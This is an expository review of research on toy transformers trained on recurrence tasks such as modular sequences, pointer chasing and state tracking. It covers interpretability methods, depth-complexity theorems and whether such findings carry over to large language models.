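# How far toy recurrence tasks explain latent computation in large models

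## Toy recurrence tasks, latent computation and external validity

In a recurrence task, each new value or state follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. Researchers who study how neural networks compute often train a small network on one such task, using only synthetic examples, and then work out how it gets its answers. Such a network is a toy model because it does one job and the researcher knows the correct solution in advance.

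Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are harder to check than toy models. Companies train them on vast amounts of text and code, nobody specifies the procedures they learn, and they often answer correctly without writing out any steps. Researchers can usually catch a wrong explanation of a toy model by comparing it with a known answer, but for a large model they mostly have no such answer. If findings from toy models hold in large ones, researchers have an easier way to learn about systems they can barely inspect. If they don't, much careful work describes only small networks.

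### Three families of task

The first family consists of number sequences. One example is the rule $q_t = q_{t-1} + q_{t-2} \bmod 127$, which adds the last two numbers and keeps the remainder after division by 127. Starting from 1 and 2, it gives 3, 5, 8, 13, 21, 34, 55, 89 and then 17, because 55 + 89 = 144 and 144 − 127 = 17. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-Task Recurrence*, trained small networks on this rule and others like it. When every earlier number is visible, each prediction takes a single addition, which is barely a chain of steps. So they also blanked out some of the numbers, as in 1, 2, 3, _, _, 13, where a network has to predict the 13 without seeing the 5 and 8 before it.

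Pointer chasing means following references to a final value. In the program K = apple, B = K, print B, the answer is apple. Each line is one step, or hop. Jin, Deng and Wang (2026), in *Transformers Stop Thinking Too Early, and a Tiny LoRA Fixes It*, mix two or three such chains in one program, so that a network cannot succeed by repeating the only noun in the program. *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (2025) uses irrelevant assignments for the same purpose. Pointer chasing tests variable binding, the ability to keep track of which value belongs to which name.

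Other tasks require repeated state updates. For example, Box 1 holds an apple, Box 2 a peach and Box 3 a clock. If we swap the contents of Boxes 1 and 2, then those of Boxes 2 and 3, Box 3 ends up with the apple. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) study an abstract version, in which a network reads a list of reorderings and gives the final order of the objects. They chose this task because, with five or more objects, a wide class of other problems, such as evaluating logical expressions, reduces to it. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) study entity tracking, which means keeping track of what the boxes hold as the text changes their contents. Their task is closer to ordinary language, with seven boxes and instructions to put, remove or move named things. They test pretrained language models, which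 learned from broad text and code and not from the task under study.

### How a transformer arrives at an answer

Nearly all the networks in question are transformers, the dominant design for language models. A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers. No layer replaces a vector outright. Each adds something to it, and the running total at each position is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the update at layer $\ell$ as

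$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h_{\ell-1}$ is the stream as it enters the layer and $h'_\ell$ is the stream once attention has made its addition.

Of the two added terms, attention moves information between positions, while the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms the information at each position separately. Attention consists of several heads in parallel. Each head computes weights over the current and earlier tokens, then copies in a mixture of their contents according to those weights. After the last layer, the network converts the final position's vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and those scores determine the next token. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass. The network then adds the new token to the text and runs again, so it makes one forward pass per token it writes.

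In the program K = apple, B = K, print B, a network could find apple in two ways. An attention head in an early layer could attend to the line that defines B and copy K into the final position, and a head in a later layer could then use K to find the first line and fetch apple. The two heads have to be in different layers because the second lookup depends on the result of the first. Alternatively, a head could first copy apple into the line B = K, so that the final position needs only one lookup. Both routes print the same word, so a researcher cannot tell from the output alone which one the network took.

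### The steps a model leaves unwritten

Latent computation is the part of a model's computation that happens in its activations, the numbers inside the network as it processes an input, and never appears in its output. A model can also write its steps out ("B is K, and K is apple"), which researchers call a chain of thought. Writing steps out adds computation, because the network takes each written token back as input and runs another forward pass. Tang and colleagues cite several studies in which chains of thought ease the limit set by the number of layers, by shifting computation from the layers into the growing text.

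Without that help, a network must do all the computation between the question and the first token of the answer in a fixed number of layers. This makes recurrence a natural test. A network that composes sixteen swaps strictly in order, with one composition per layer, needs fifteen layers. If it merges neighbouring swaps into pairs, then pairs into fours, and so on, it needs four. Li and colleagues describe both schemes. Under either one, the required depth grows with the sequence, so a researcher can lengthen the sequence until it requires more layers than the network has.

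Real models tend to fail on much shorter chains than their layer counts would suggest. Jin and colleagues measured the longest chain that pretrained models follow with at least 80% accuracy when they must answer immediately. Two models from one family, OLMo-3-7B with 32 layers and OLMo-3-32B with 64, both managed about 2.6 lines. So depth limits how long a chain a model can follow, but it poorly predicts how long a chain the model will follow in practice. A model can also answer wrongly while still having access to its input. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) gave the pretrained model Gemma 4 26B histories of swaps among three to five objects and required an immediate answer. The model's errors came from updating the state, and it still had access to the events themselves.

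A written chain of thought does not make the rest of the computation visible. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026), a position paper, argues that reasoning takes place mainly in the activations and that the written text is only a partial interface to it. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) puts the capacity of a written token at about 15 bits and that of an internal vector of 2,560 numbers at roughly 40,960 bits. These are upper bounds, and a network may use far less of the vector's capacity.

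### Four tools for looking inside

A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, trained to read information from a model's activations. One could train a probe on the activations at the line B = K to name the noun that B finally stands for. If it scores well on new programs, the noun is recoverable from that line, but the model may not use it. Barez and colleagues point out that activations can hold leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses, and that a probe with enough capacity can score well even on activations that lack the information. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) recounts work in which a nonlinear probe recovered grammatical structure more accurately than comparable linear ones, so a linear probe that fails may have missed information that is there.

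Activation patching tests whether a model uses the information in an activation. The researcher runs the model on two inputs, copies an activation from one run into the other, and checks whether the output changes to match. *PatchLens* (2026), a guide for non-experts, gives an example in which a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with Paris and "The Colosseum is in" with Rome. The researcher then runs the Colosseum sentence again, replacing the activation at one layer and position with the one from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer moves towards Paris, that activation carried information the model uses to choose between the two cities.

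*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains that the direction of copying matters. Copying activations from a run that shows the behaviour into a run that lacks it reveals which activations are sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying in the opposite direction reveals which are necessary for it. Neither result identifies the complete mechanism. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that such an intervention supports a claim about the edit's effect on the tested prompts, but that a claim to have found *the* mechanism, or one that operates on new kinds of prompt, needs further evidence.

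Ablation replaces a part's output with zero, an average or noise. If accuracy collapses, the part probably matters. However, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) warns that zeros and noise can push a network into states it would not normally reach, and some of the damage then comes from the unusual state rather than the loss of the part. A part can also matter even if ablating it does little damage, because large models often have several routes to the same behaviour.

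The logit lens uses the model's final conversion to turn the residual stream at a middle layer into token scores. In the pointer example, it might show K at one layer and apple a few layers later. The method is quick and often suggestive, but it does not intervene on the model, so it cannot show that the model used the K. Middle layers may also store information in a form that the final conversion decodes incorrectly.

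Researchers use these tools to try to isolate a circuit, a subset of the network's components and connections that carries out a behaviour. Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically accounts for 60–80% of the variation in the behaviour it is supposed to explain.

### Three kinds of validity

*Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) borrows terms from the social sciences for the ways a study can go wrong. The paper is about the effect of changes in training, but the terms apply just as well to claims about mechanisms.

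Internal validity is how well a study supports its claim about the model it examined. Chen and colleagues replaced the early numbers in a sequence with random ones and kept a short stretch that followed the rule. Five networks trained on a pair of rules still continued the sequence with at least 98% accuracy. Attention maps of their networks showed some weight on the early numbers, so anyone relying on the maps could have wrongly concluded that these five networks' predictions depended on those numbers.

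Construct validity is the extent to which a task measures the ability it is meant to stand for. Suppose the rule is that each number in a sequence is the sum of the previous three. This can be rewritten as $q_t = 2q_{t-1} - q_{t-4}$, which uses only two earlier numbers. A network that learns this shortcut gets the right answers without performing the three-number addition the researcher intended, so a high score does not show which method the network used.

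External validity is how far a finding holds for models, tasks and conditions other than those studied. König and colleagues see poor external validity as the main danger when small models stand in for large ones, and further small experiments cannot remove it, because somebody has to check the finding at the larger scale. The stand-ins they have in mind are scaled-down versions of the same training recipe, and even their predictions often fail when the recipe changes. Toy recurrence models are weaker stand-ins because they differ from large language models in size, training data and task all at once, but they offer better internal validity. Because Li and colleagues knew the task's rule, they could write out several candidate algorithms beforehand, along with the pattern that probes and patching should produce under each, and then see which pattern appeared.

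### What might carry over

"The finding generalises" can mean several quite different things. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, asks what it would take for two models to have the same circuit at all, and proposes that they might correspond in function, in position, in when the circuit forms during training, in how its parts connect, or in geometry. For toy recurrence tasks, five possibilities are worth keeping apart:

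1. *The same parts.* Corresponding heads and MLPs do the job in both models. The correspondence cannot lie in their numbering. Trott notes that the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so even two networks with the same design and data have no reason to assign a function to the same numbered head. Relative depth could match, or a pattern of connection in which one type of head feeds another.
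2. *The same algorithm.* Both models go through the same steps, whatever components carry them out. Barez and colleagues call this weak universality. It can fail without any change of scale: the transformers that Li and colleagues trained to track reorderings settled on one of two algorithms, and which one was largely a matter of chance.
3. *The same general kind of representation.* Both models store information in a similar form, for instance as a direction in the space of activations, though they may do different things with it. This asks for less than strong universality, the idea that separately trained models converge on one shared set of representations.
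4. *The same limit.* Both models fail beyond some length. If the cause is depth, the limit should bind any network of that depth. If the cause is a habit that training happened to produce, another model need not share it.
5. *Only the usefulness of a method.* Nothing that researchers found in the toy model recurs in the large one, but a technique that gave the right verdict where they knew the answer earns some trust where they do not.

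Shared limits, shared algorithms and shared implementations require different evidence. If a toy model and a large one both fail at six hops, there is reason to suspect a common limit, but they may not share an algorithm. A model that follows the chain line by line and one that merges links in pairs could fail at the same length. Patching might distinguish the two algorithms, because their steps would occur in different layers. A researcher who found the same steps in both models would still have to look again for the heads that carry them out.

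## What theorems say about recurrence in a network of fixed depth

A limit that follows from depth alone applies to every network of that depth, from toy models to frontier models. Researchers can prove that some setting of a transformer's weights solves a task, or that no setting does, without training a network or extrapolating from one trained network to another. But the real network must meet the proof's assumptions, and a proof that suitable weights exist doesn't show whether training will find them.

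### Eight lines in three rounds

Suppose a program sets A = apple, B = A, C = B and so on through H = G, then prints H. Following the chain one link at a time takes eight lookups. The first goes from H to G, the second from G to F, and the eighth from A to apple. A transformer that did one lookup per layer would need eight layers.

Pointer doubling is faster because it updates every line at once. Each line starts by holding the name on its right-hand side. Each round replaces the name a line holds with whatever that name's line held at the end of the previous round. A line that holds apple keeps it.

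| Line | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = apple | apple | apple | apple | apple |
| B = A | A | apple | apple | apple |
| C = B | B | A | apple | apple |
| D = C | C | B | apple | apple |
| E = D | D | C | A | apple |
| F = E | E | D | B | apple |
| G = F | F | E | C | apple |
| H = G | G | F | D | apple |

Line H starts with G. In round 1 it copies F from line G. Line F was also updated in round 1 and now holds D, so in round 2 line H copies D and moves up two places instead of one. In round 3 it copies apple from line D. Its reach has doubled each round, from one step to eight, and the print position needs one more lookup to read the answer from line H. A chain of 1,024 lines would take ten rounds.

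Attention suits this procedure because every position can do its lookup in the same layer. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, proved a precise version for a task they call k-hop induction heads, which uses a string of letters instead of a program. One hop goes back to the previous occurrence of the current letter and then moves to the letter just after it. In the string baebcabebdea, the final a leads to a b, and a second hop from that b leads to c. They constructed a transformer that makes $k$ hops with

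$$L = \lfloor \log_2 k \rfloor + 2$$

layers and one attention head per layer. Eight hops take five layers, and sixteen take six.

Sanford and colleagues also argued that a transformer of limited width cannot do much better when the number of hops grows with the input. This argument depends on the one-versus-two-cycle conjecture, which says that computers working in parallel, each with a small memory, need a number of communication rounds proportional to $\log N$ to tell one ring of $N$ nodes from two rings of half that size. They proved that these computers can simulate a transformer using a constant number of rounds per layer, so a much shallower transformer would contradict the conjecture.

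### Why the grouping must not matter

Doubling merges steps before the start of the chain is known. This works only if the steps are associative, meaning that $(a \circ b) \circ c = a \circ (b \circ c)$. Swaps of boxes are associative because regrouping them never changes the result, even though reordering them can. Subtraction is not associative, since $(10 - 3) - 2$ is 5 but $10 - (3 - 2)$ is 9.

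The remedy is to merge the operations and leave the numbers until last. "Subtract 3" followed by "subtract 2" is "subtract 5", whatever the starting number. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, applied this idea to every process with finitely many states. They write the process as

$$q_t = \delta(q_{t-1}, \sigma_t),$$

where $q_t$ is the state and $\sigma_t$ the input at step $t$. Each input defines a function from old states to new ones, and composition of functions is always associative. A transformer can therefore merge the functions pairwise, as it can with swaps, and find the state after $T$ inputs with a number of layers proportional to $\log T$. The price is width: in their construction the MLPs grow with the square of the number of states.

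*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) states the principle more generally. If $b$ layers can carry out an associative operation once, a transformer with depth proportional to $b \log n$ can use it to combine $n$ values.

The number sequences of the previous section also fit this scheme. The rule $q_t = q_{t-1} + q_{t-2} \bmod 127$ is a matrix acting on the last two terms:

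$$\begin{pmatrix} q_t \\ q_{t-1} \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} q_{t-1} \\ q_{t-2} \end{pmatrix} \bmod 127.$$

Squaring the matrix three times gives an eight-step jump, $q_{t+8} = 34q_t + 21q_{t-1} \bmod 127$. Starting from 1 and 2, this yields $34 \cdot 2 + 21 \cdot 1 = 89$, the correct tenth term. Because the matrix is the same in every example, training could store 34 and 21 directly in the weights, and the network would skip eight steps in one. A long gap in such a sequence therefore need not require depth. In a list of swaps, however, the operations change from one input to the next, so the network has to combine them while processing each input.

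### When a fixed number of layers is enough

Liu and colleagues use "shortcut" for any solution with far fewer layers than steps. Such a shortcut can carry out the intended computation exactly, unlike a trick that happens to give the right answers. Some shortcuts need the same number of layers for any input length. For example, one layer can determine whether a light switch is on after many flips, because its attention can count the flips and its MLP can check whether the count is even. Two layers are enough to track a walker on a line with a wall at each end.

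Liu and colleagues proved that a fixed depth is enough whenever the process is solvable, which roughly means that it decomposes into counters that wrap around and overwritable memory cells. The standard exception is $S_5$, the group of all rearrangements of five objects. The 60 even rearrangements form a smaller group, $A_5$, which is also an exception.

Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) explain the exception in terms of circuits in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*. The class $\mathsf{TC}^0$ contains the problems that can be solved by circuits of constant depth and polynomial size whose gates can count their inputs. Earlier work had shown that transformers of fixed depth can solve only problems in this class. The class $\mathsf{NC}^1$ allows depth to grow with the logarithm of the input length. The $S_5$ word problem, which is to compute the outcome of a list of rearrangements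 of five objects, is as hard as any problem in $\mathsf{NC}^1$. If the two classes differ, no transformer of fixed depth can answer "where does ball 5 end up?" for swap lists of every length.

Merrill and colleagues proved that the same holds for state-space models such as Mamba, even though these process text through a running state. A traditional recurrent network, which feeds its state through a nonlinear function at each token, needs just one layer. It is at a disadvantage on k-hop, where Sanford and colleagues proved that a recurrent network needs either $k$ layers or a very large state. A network's success on one recurrence task is therefore a poor guide to its success on another. Small changes of format also matter. Merrill and colleagues note that one published format for tracking the contents of boxes is not as hard as $S_5$, while a story in which five people trade coins is.

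An impossibility result of this kind guarantees only that a network fails on some input. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) proves a stronger result about average accuracy over random inputs. For $A_5$, the accuracy of any fixed transformer that answers without a chain of thought, however it is trained, falls towards 1 in 60, the rate of guessing, as the sequence gets longer. In the paper's experiments, deeper networks handled longer sequences before their accuracy collapsed.

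### Four levels of state tracking

$S_5$ is an extreme case, and most state tracking in ordinary text or code may be easier. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (November 2026) sorts state-tracking problems into four nested levels, which correspond to ways of assigning variables in a program.

| Level | What an update may do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| r-trivial | set a variable once | let x = 4 |
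| aperiodic | overwrite it with a given value | x = 4, later x = 2 |
| soluble | change it using its own value | x = x + 5 |
| general | copy or swap variables | x = y |

Which problems a transformer can solve depends on its numerical precision. With a fixed number of bits per number, a standard transformer can solve r-trivial problems at every length, and at most some aperiodic ones, depending on how it rounds. With extra bits in the attention calculation alone, it can solve some of the aperiodic problems. If the number of bits instead grows with the logarithm of the input length, and attention spreads its weight evenly over the best-matching tokens, the transformer can solve every soluble problem and, assuming $\mathsf{TC}^0$ and $\mathsf{NC}^1$ differ, no harder ones. One version of Gated DeltaNet, a recent recurrent design, can reach all four levels even with fixed precision.

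### Opaque serial depth

These results describe how difficulty grows, but they put no number on a particular model. Counting layers is a crude substitute, since one attention layer performs more operations in sequence than one linear layer. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, count elementary operations. They treat the network as a circuit in which each gate either combines two numbers, for instance by adding or multiplying them, or applies a simple function to one. The depth of a network $f_\theta$ is then

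$$\mathrm{Depth}(f_\theta) = \min_{C} \max_{P \in C} \mathrm{Length}(P),$$

where $C$ ranges over circuits of polynomial size that compute the same function and $P$ over the paths through each circuit. Opaque serial depth is the largest such depth between points that a human can interpret. For an ordinary language model, Brown-Cohen and colleagues take those points to be the input tokens and the tokens the model writes.

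Finding the shallowest circuit for a large network is infeasible, so researchers measure the depth of a known circuit, which gives an upper bound. Adding four numbers has depth 2, because two additions can run side by side before a third combines their results. A small MLP with one input, two hidden layers of four units and one output has depth at most 9. For Google's Gemma 3 models at their maximum text length, the bounds run from 4,490 for the 1-billion-parameter version to 11,662 for the 27-billion one. Doubling the text length adds only 20 to the larger bound. These bounds are not counts of reasoning steps, since a single lookup uses many elementary operations.

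In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few of many parallel MLPs, called experts, so adding experts increases the number of parameters without lengthening the path. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' automatic calculator gave a depth of 4,096 for one such design with 11 billion active parameters, against 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B. The comparison does not hold the number of layers or the length of the text constant, so the experts may account for only part of the difference.

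Recurrence has a much larger effect. In a transformer with $L$ layers, vectors of size $D$ and $T$ tokens, opaque depth grows as $L(\log T + \log D)$. If recurrent blocks replace attention, a path can also run from token to token, and the bound becomes $(L + T)\log D$, which grows linearly with the length of the text. If a model feeds its final vector back in as its next "thought", without turning it into a word, each such step adds the whole network's depth again. If the model has a lasting memory of uninterpretable vectors, $L$, $T$ and $D$ no longer bound opaque depth. These results all depend on which points count as interpretable, a judgement that also matters when researchers use the measure in safety arguments.

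### What the proofs take for granted

The impossibility results concern inputs that grow without limit. For any fixed length, a large enough network could in principle store every answer in a table, and doubling needs a far smaller network. Merrill and Sabharwal showed that $4\lceil \log_2 n \rceil + 5$ layers suffice to track any process with finitely many states through $n$ updates. By this formula, 32 layers are enough for 64 updates and 80 layers for 262,144. (Their introduction gives different figures, 107 and 440,000.) These lengths are lower bounds, since a better construction might handle more updates with the same depth.

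Most of the proofs also let the number of bits of precision grow with the logarithm of the input length, which is enough to record a token's position. Real networks keep the number of bits fixed. The impossibility results still hold for them, because a transformer with fewer bits can do no more than one with more bits, but the constructions may not work on very long inputs.

The third assumption is that certain conjectures are true. As of early December 2026, nobody has proved that $\mathsf{TC}^0$ is separate from $\mathsf{NC}^1$, and both *Ceiling of a Task* and the November hierarchy assume it. Nobody appears to have settled the one-versus-two-cycle conjecture either.

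Wide belief in a conjecture may be weaker evidence than it was a year ago. In October, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that one of their models had disproved the exponential time hypothesis, on which hundreds of studies rely. According to The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret*, the researchers who proposed the hypothesis are helping organise an independent review of the two announcements. The theorems in this section do not use that hypothesis. In November the two companies proved another long-standing conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, as Root.cz reported in *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026). That result concerns computing polynomials with arithmetic operations and does not settle the question about constant-depth circuits.

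Proofs that circuits cannot do something are still rare. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* describes a new proof that any circuit checking a list for duplicates needs slightly more than linearly many gates. Earlier bounds for general circuits on comparable problems were only linear. A proof separating $\mathsf{TC}^0$ from $\mathsf{NC}^1$ would have to rule out circuits of every polynomial size, but only those of constant depth.

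If the two classes turned out to be equal, the argument that fixed-depth transformers cannot solve the $S_5$ task would fail. Pointer doubling and the other constructions would still work. The training experiments would also stand, since they measure what networks learned rather than what is impossible.

### From possible weights to actual behaviour

On some tasks, training comes close to the theory. Sanford and colleagues trained transformers with two to six layers on up to sixteen hops. Each extra layer roughly doubled the number of hops the network could learn, and the threshold for learning $k$ hops was $\lfloor \log_2 k \rfloor + 2$ layers. The attention patterns matched intermediate results in their construction. Merrill and Sabharwal trained networks on $A_5$ and found that each doubling of the sequence length required about 4.8 more layers. By their fitted line, a 24-layer network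 could handle roughly 310 updates, well beyond the 16 their formula guarantees. Doubling the width of a six-layer network added only about seven updates.

In other cases, training falls short. Merrill and colleagues compared $A_5$ with another 60-element group that constant-depth circuits can handle, but their transformers still needed more layers for the second group as sequences grew. The experiment does not show whether transformers cannot express the constant-depth solution or training does not find it. Transformers of logarithmic depth can also solve connectivity, which asks whether a path links two points in a graph. Yet *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) cites work in which transformers had more trouble learning connectivity as graphs grew.

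A learned solution can also be fragile. Liu and colleagues got above 99% accuracy on all 19 processes they tried, but this was the best of 20 training runs, and training was unstable. On the light-switch task, accuracy fell when the share of flips differed from that in training, probably because the networks had learned to count flips and then convert the count to odd or even, which fails for counts they had rarely seen. A recurrent network trained on the same task kept perfect accuracy.

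Models without training on the task do even worse. In *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models*, pretrained models with 7 billion parameters did well on r-trivial problems, reached about 90% on aperiodic ones and scored at chance on general ones at every length tested. Four frontier models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, did well on the easier r-trivial and aperiodic problems but fell to chance on soluble and general ones somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. Because the frontier models are reasoning models, their failures do not measure what a single forward pass can do.

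The gap between what theory allows and what models do is widest for pointer chains. By Sanford and colleagues' formula, 32 layers are enough for about two billion hops, but Jin and colleagues' 32-layer OLMo model handled fewer than three lines. No depth theorem rules out success at that length, so the explanation has to come from what the model learned.

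## Small networks trained on numerical recurrences

Chen and colleagues varied the rules, the training sequences and the choice of which numbers to hide, then tested which formula the trained networks were applying. Most of their rules have the form

$$q_t = a_1 q_{t-1} + a_2 q_{t-2} \bmod 127,$$

so two coefficients identify a rule. The pair (1, 1) is the addition rule from the earlier sections. With a single prediction it is plain modular addition, which small networks can solve using sines and cosines. The pair (2, 3) doubles the last number and adds three times the one before.

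Two starting numbers determine a whole sequence, so each rule has 127² = 16,129 sequences. Chen and colleagues trained on 70% of these and tested on the rest. Because a stretch of one sequence is often the start of another, a random split would have leaked test answers into the training set. They avoided this by assigning whole cycles of numbers to either the training set or the test set, splitting at most one cycle between the two. Their standard network had two layers and a residual stream 1,024 numbers wide.

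### Labelled and hidden rules

In the labelled version of the task, a tag before each number identifies the rule that produces it, and the rule can change at every step. In the hidden version, each sequence follows one rule throughout, and the network has to use the numbers to predict how the sequence continues.

| Rules | Training | Learned with two layers | Learned by larger networks |
|---|---|---|---|
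| Labelled | all rules at once | 10 | 20 (four layers) |
| Hidden | all rules at once | 2 | 3 (more layers or more width) |
| Hidden | rules added one by one | 5 | 10 (four layers) |

Four hidden rules at once defeated even a network with 12 layers and one with a width of 4,096. Both got high accuracy on the training sequences and near-chance accuracy on new ones, so they had memorised. (Another passage of the paper puts the limit of joint training at four rules, not three.)

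These networks had enough capacity for the task. Chen and colleagues set the weights of a two-layer transformer by hand so that it handles any fixed pool of hidden rules. The first layer checks every rule in the pool against the numbers at each position. The second layer gathers the two latest checks, discards the rules that failed and computes the next number from those that remain. Several rules may remain, but any rules that fit the last four numbers also agree on the next one. By the paper's formulas, ten rules need a width of 28 and at most 7,530 MLP units per layer. The standard network has a width of 1,024 and 8,192 MLP units per layer.

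Changing the order of training closed part of the gap. Chen and colleagues started with two rules and added another whenever accuracy reached 95%, while continuing to train on the earlier ones. With this curriculum, two-layer networks learned five hidden rules. A curriculum also enabled a four-layer network to learn two hidden rules with missing numbers, a task it had failed under joint training.

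The gap between ten labelled rules and two hidden ones may be partly due to the size of the training sets, as well as the labels. The labelled networks trained on 300,000 sequences, while 70% of the sequences for two hidden rules is about 22,600, and a smaller training set is easier to memorise.

### Reading the rule from the activations

Chen and colleagues trained linear probes to tell whether a sequence followed rule (1, 1) or rule (2, 3). They scored the probes on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the first layer of all six networks, the scores were between 0.48 and 0.49. In the second-layer MLPs, they were at least 0.996. Scores for the second-layer attention heads ranged from 0.50 in one network to 0.99 in another.

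Two of the six networks had only one layer, and one-layer networks can learn hidden rules too, although they need much more training. Their success can't be explained by a first layer that collects evidence and a second that identifies the rule. One of the two gave the right continuation at least 99.5% of the time on sequences with a random opening, even though the probes found no trace of the rule's identity in it. Chen and colleagues leave open how one-layer networks do this. Their hand-built network suggests part of an answer, since a network can predict the next number without choosing a single rule.

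The probes scored highly in the second layer, but Chen and colleagues did not test whether the networks use the information that the probes found. They intervened on the networks' inputs, not on the activations that the probes read.

### Subtracting a rule from itself

The shortcut for the rule $q_t = q_{t-1} + q_{t-2} + q_{t-3}$, mentioned in the first section, takes one subtraction to derive. One step earlier, the same rule gives $q_{t-1} = q_{t-2} + q_{t-3} + q_{t-4}$. Subtracting this from the original cancels the two shared terms:

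$$q_t - q_{t-1} = q_{t-1} - q_{t-4}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad q_t = 2q_{t-1} - q_{t-4}.$$

Starting from 1, 2, 3, the rule gives 6, 11, 20 and 37. The shortcut also gives 37, as 2 · 20 − 3, but it can't produce the 6 because it uses the term four places back, and only three terms come before the 6. Chen and colleagues call the number of early predictions that a shortcut misses its delay, which is 1 here. The rule $q_t = 2q_{t-1} + 6q_{t-2} + 9q_{t-3}$ has the shortcut $q_t = 16q_{t-2} + 81q_{t-6}$, with a delay of 3.

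To tell which formula a network used, Chen and colleagues gave trained networks random numbers that follow no rule. After 5, 90, 14, 60, the three-number addition rule gives 37 and its shortcut gives 115. From the networks' predictions on many such sequences, they worked out which earlier numbers each network used and with what coefficients.

The delay largely determined what the networks learned. With delays of 1 and 3, they learned the shortcut easily but struggled with the predictions the shortcut misses. With delays of 5 and 7, they learned the shortcut first and the original rule later. With delays of 9 and 13, they mostly learned the original rule without learning the shortcut first, although one network with a delay of 9 switched to the shortcut at late positions. This is probably because a longer delay leaves fewer positions where the shortcut helps.

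Training minimises the error summed over all positions, so getting only the first prediction wrong adds little to the total. Chen and colleagues made an error on the first prediction count 40 times as much, without changing the architecture or the task. A network whose rule had a shortcut with delay 1 then applied the original rule at every position they tested, but it learned the later positions more slowly.

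A good average score can hide a network's reliance on a shortcut. Some networks trained on pairs of hidden three-number rules reached about 95% accuracy overall but failed at the first prediction, where no shortcut was available. With four-number rules, the networks succeeded only where a two-number shortcut existed.

### What missing numbers change

Networks also use other formulas when some numbers are hidden. If the last two numbers are missing, rule (1, 1) implies $q_t = 3q_{t-3} + 2q_{t-4}$, so a network can predict $q_t$ without computing the missing numbers. The matrix form of the rule makes this kind of jump possible. Chen and colleagues tested one network with three patterns of gaps and found that it used such alternative formulas in each. The formulas they recovered matched between 90.0% and 98.8% of its predictions on random inputs. Each pattern needs its own formula, so even a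 single rule requires several. Extra depth helped, and so did extra width, perhaps because a wide network can hold more formulas side by side.

Training with gaps can affect a network even when no numbers are missing. The five networks that still predicted well when the early numbers were random had all been trained without gaps. These networks were not recognising a sequence from its opening and recalling the rest. But their predictions did not depend only on the last three numbers, because changing just the number before those three lowered accuracy to 91.6% in the worst case.

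The test can be stricter when the rules are labelled, because the tag supplies the rule and every number can be random. Four networks trained without gaps followed the labelled rule every time. Chen and colleagues also trained four networks with occasional single numbers missing, and two of these failed the test. Those two applied rule (2, 3) perfectly but followed rule (1, 1) in only 29% and 59% of cases, even though both numbers they needed were visible. They had apparently learned to use older numbers too, which would go unnoticed on ordinary sequences because the older numbers always fit the recent ones.

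### An earlier account, layer by layer

Chen and colleagues recovered exact formulas but mostly did not trace them to particular heads and MLPs. Bhargav and Gu (2024) had tried to explain what each layer does in *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers*. Their sequences follow $a_n = c\,a_{n-1} + d$ and use decimals instead of remainders. Each $a_n$ is a vector of 40 numbers that share one $c$. The network must infer a new $c$ and $d$ for every sequence. Three terms are enough, because subtracting consecutive steps gives $a_2 - a_1 = c\,(a_1 - a_0)$. Bhargav and Gu trained a three-layer transformer to a mean squared error of 0.0001.

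In Bhargav and Gu's account, the first layer makes a rough estimate of the next value by copying. Nearly all its heads attend to the previous value and add it to the current one, multiplied by 2.1 to 2.5. The middle layer does almost nothing. Replacing its heads' outputs with their averages raised the error to 0.0002, which Bhargav and Gu treat as negligible although it is twice the original. The heads in the last layer correct the estimate by attending to values similar to the current one and subtracting them.

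The strongest evidence concerns where the last layer attends. Bhargav and Gu replaced the matrix that determines attention in five of that layer's eight heads with a random approximation of the identity matrix, so that attention depended on similarity alone. This replacement did not change the error.

The copying step explains little of the network's accuracy. If $d = 0$, the true next value is $c^2 a_{n-1}$, while copying with a factor of 2.3 gives $(c + 2.3)\,a_{n-1}$. For $c = -1$ the two multipliers are 1 and 1.3, but for $c = 0.5$ they are 0.25 and 2.8, so the estimate has the right sign but is more than ten times too large. Some later part of the network must adapt the estimate to $c$, and Bhargav and Gu do not show how. One candidate is the MLPs, which hold about three quarters of the network's parameters and about which Bhargav and Gu could say little. They call their overall explanation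 a conjecture.

### Two standards for a complete explanation

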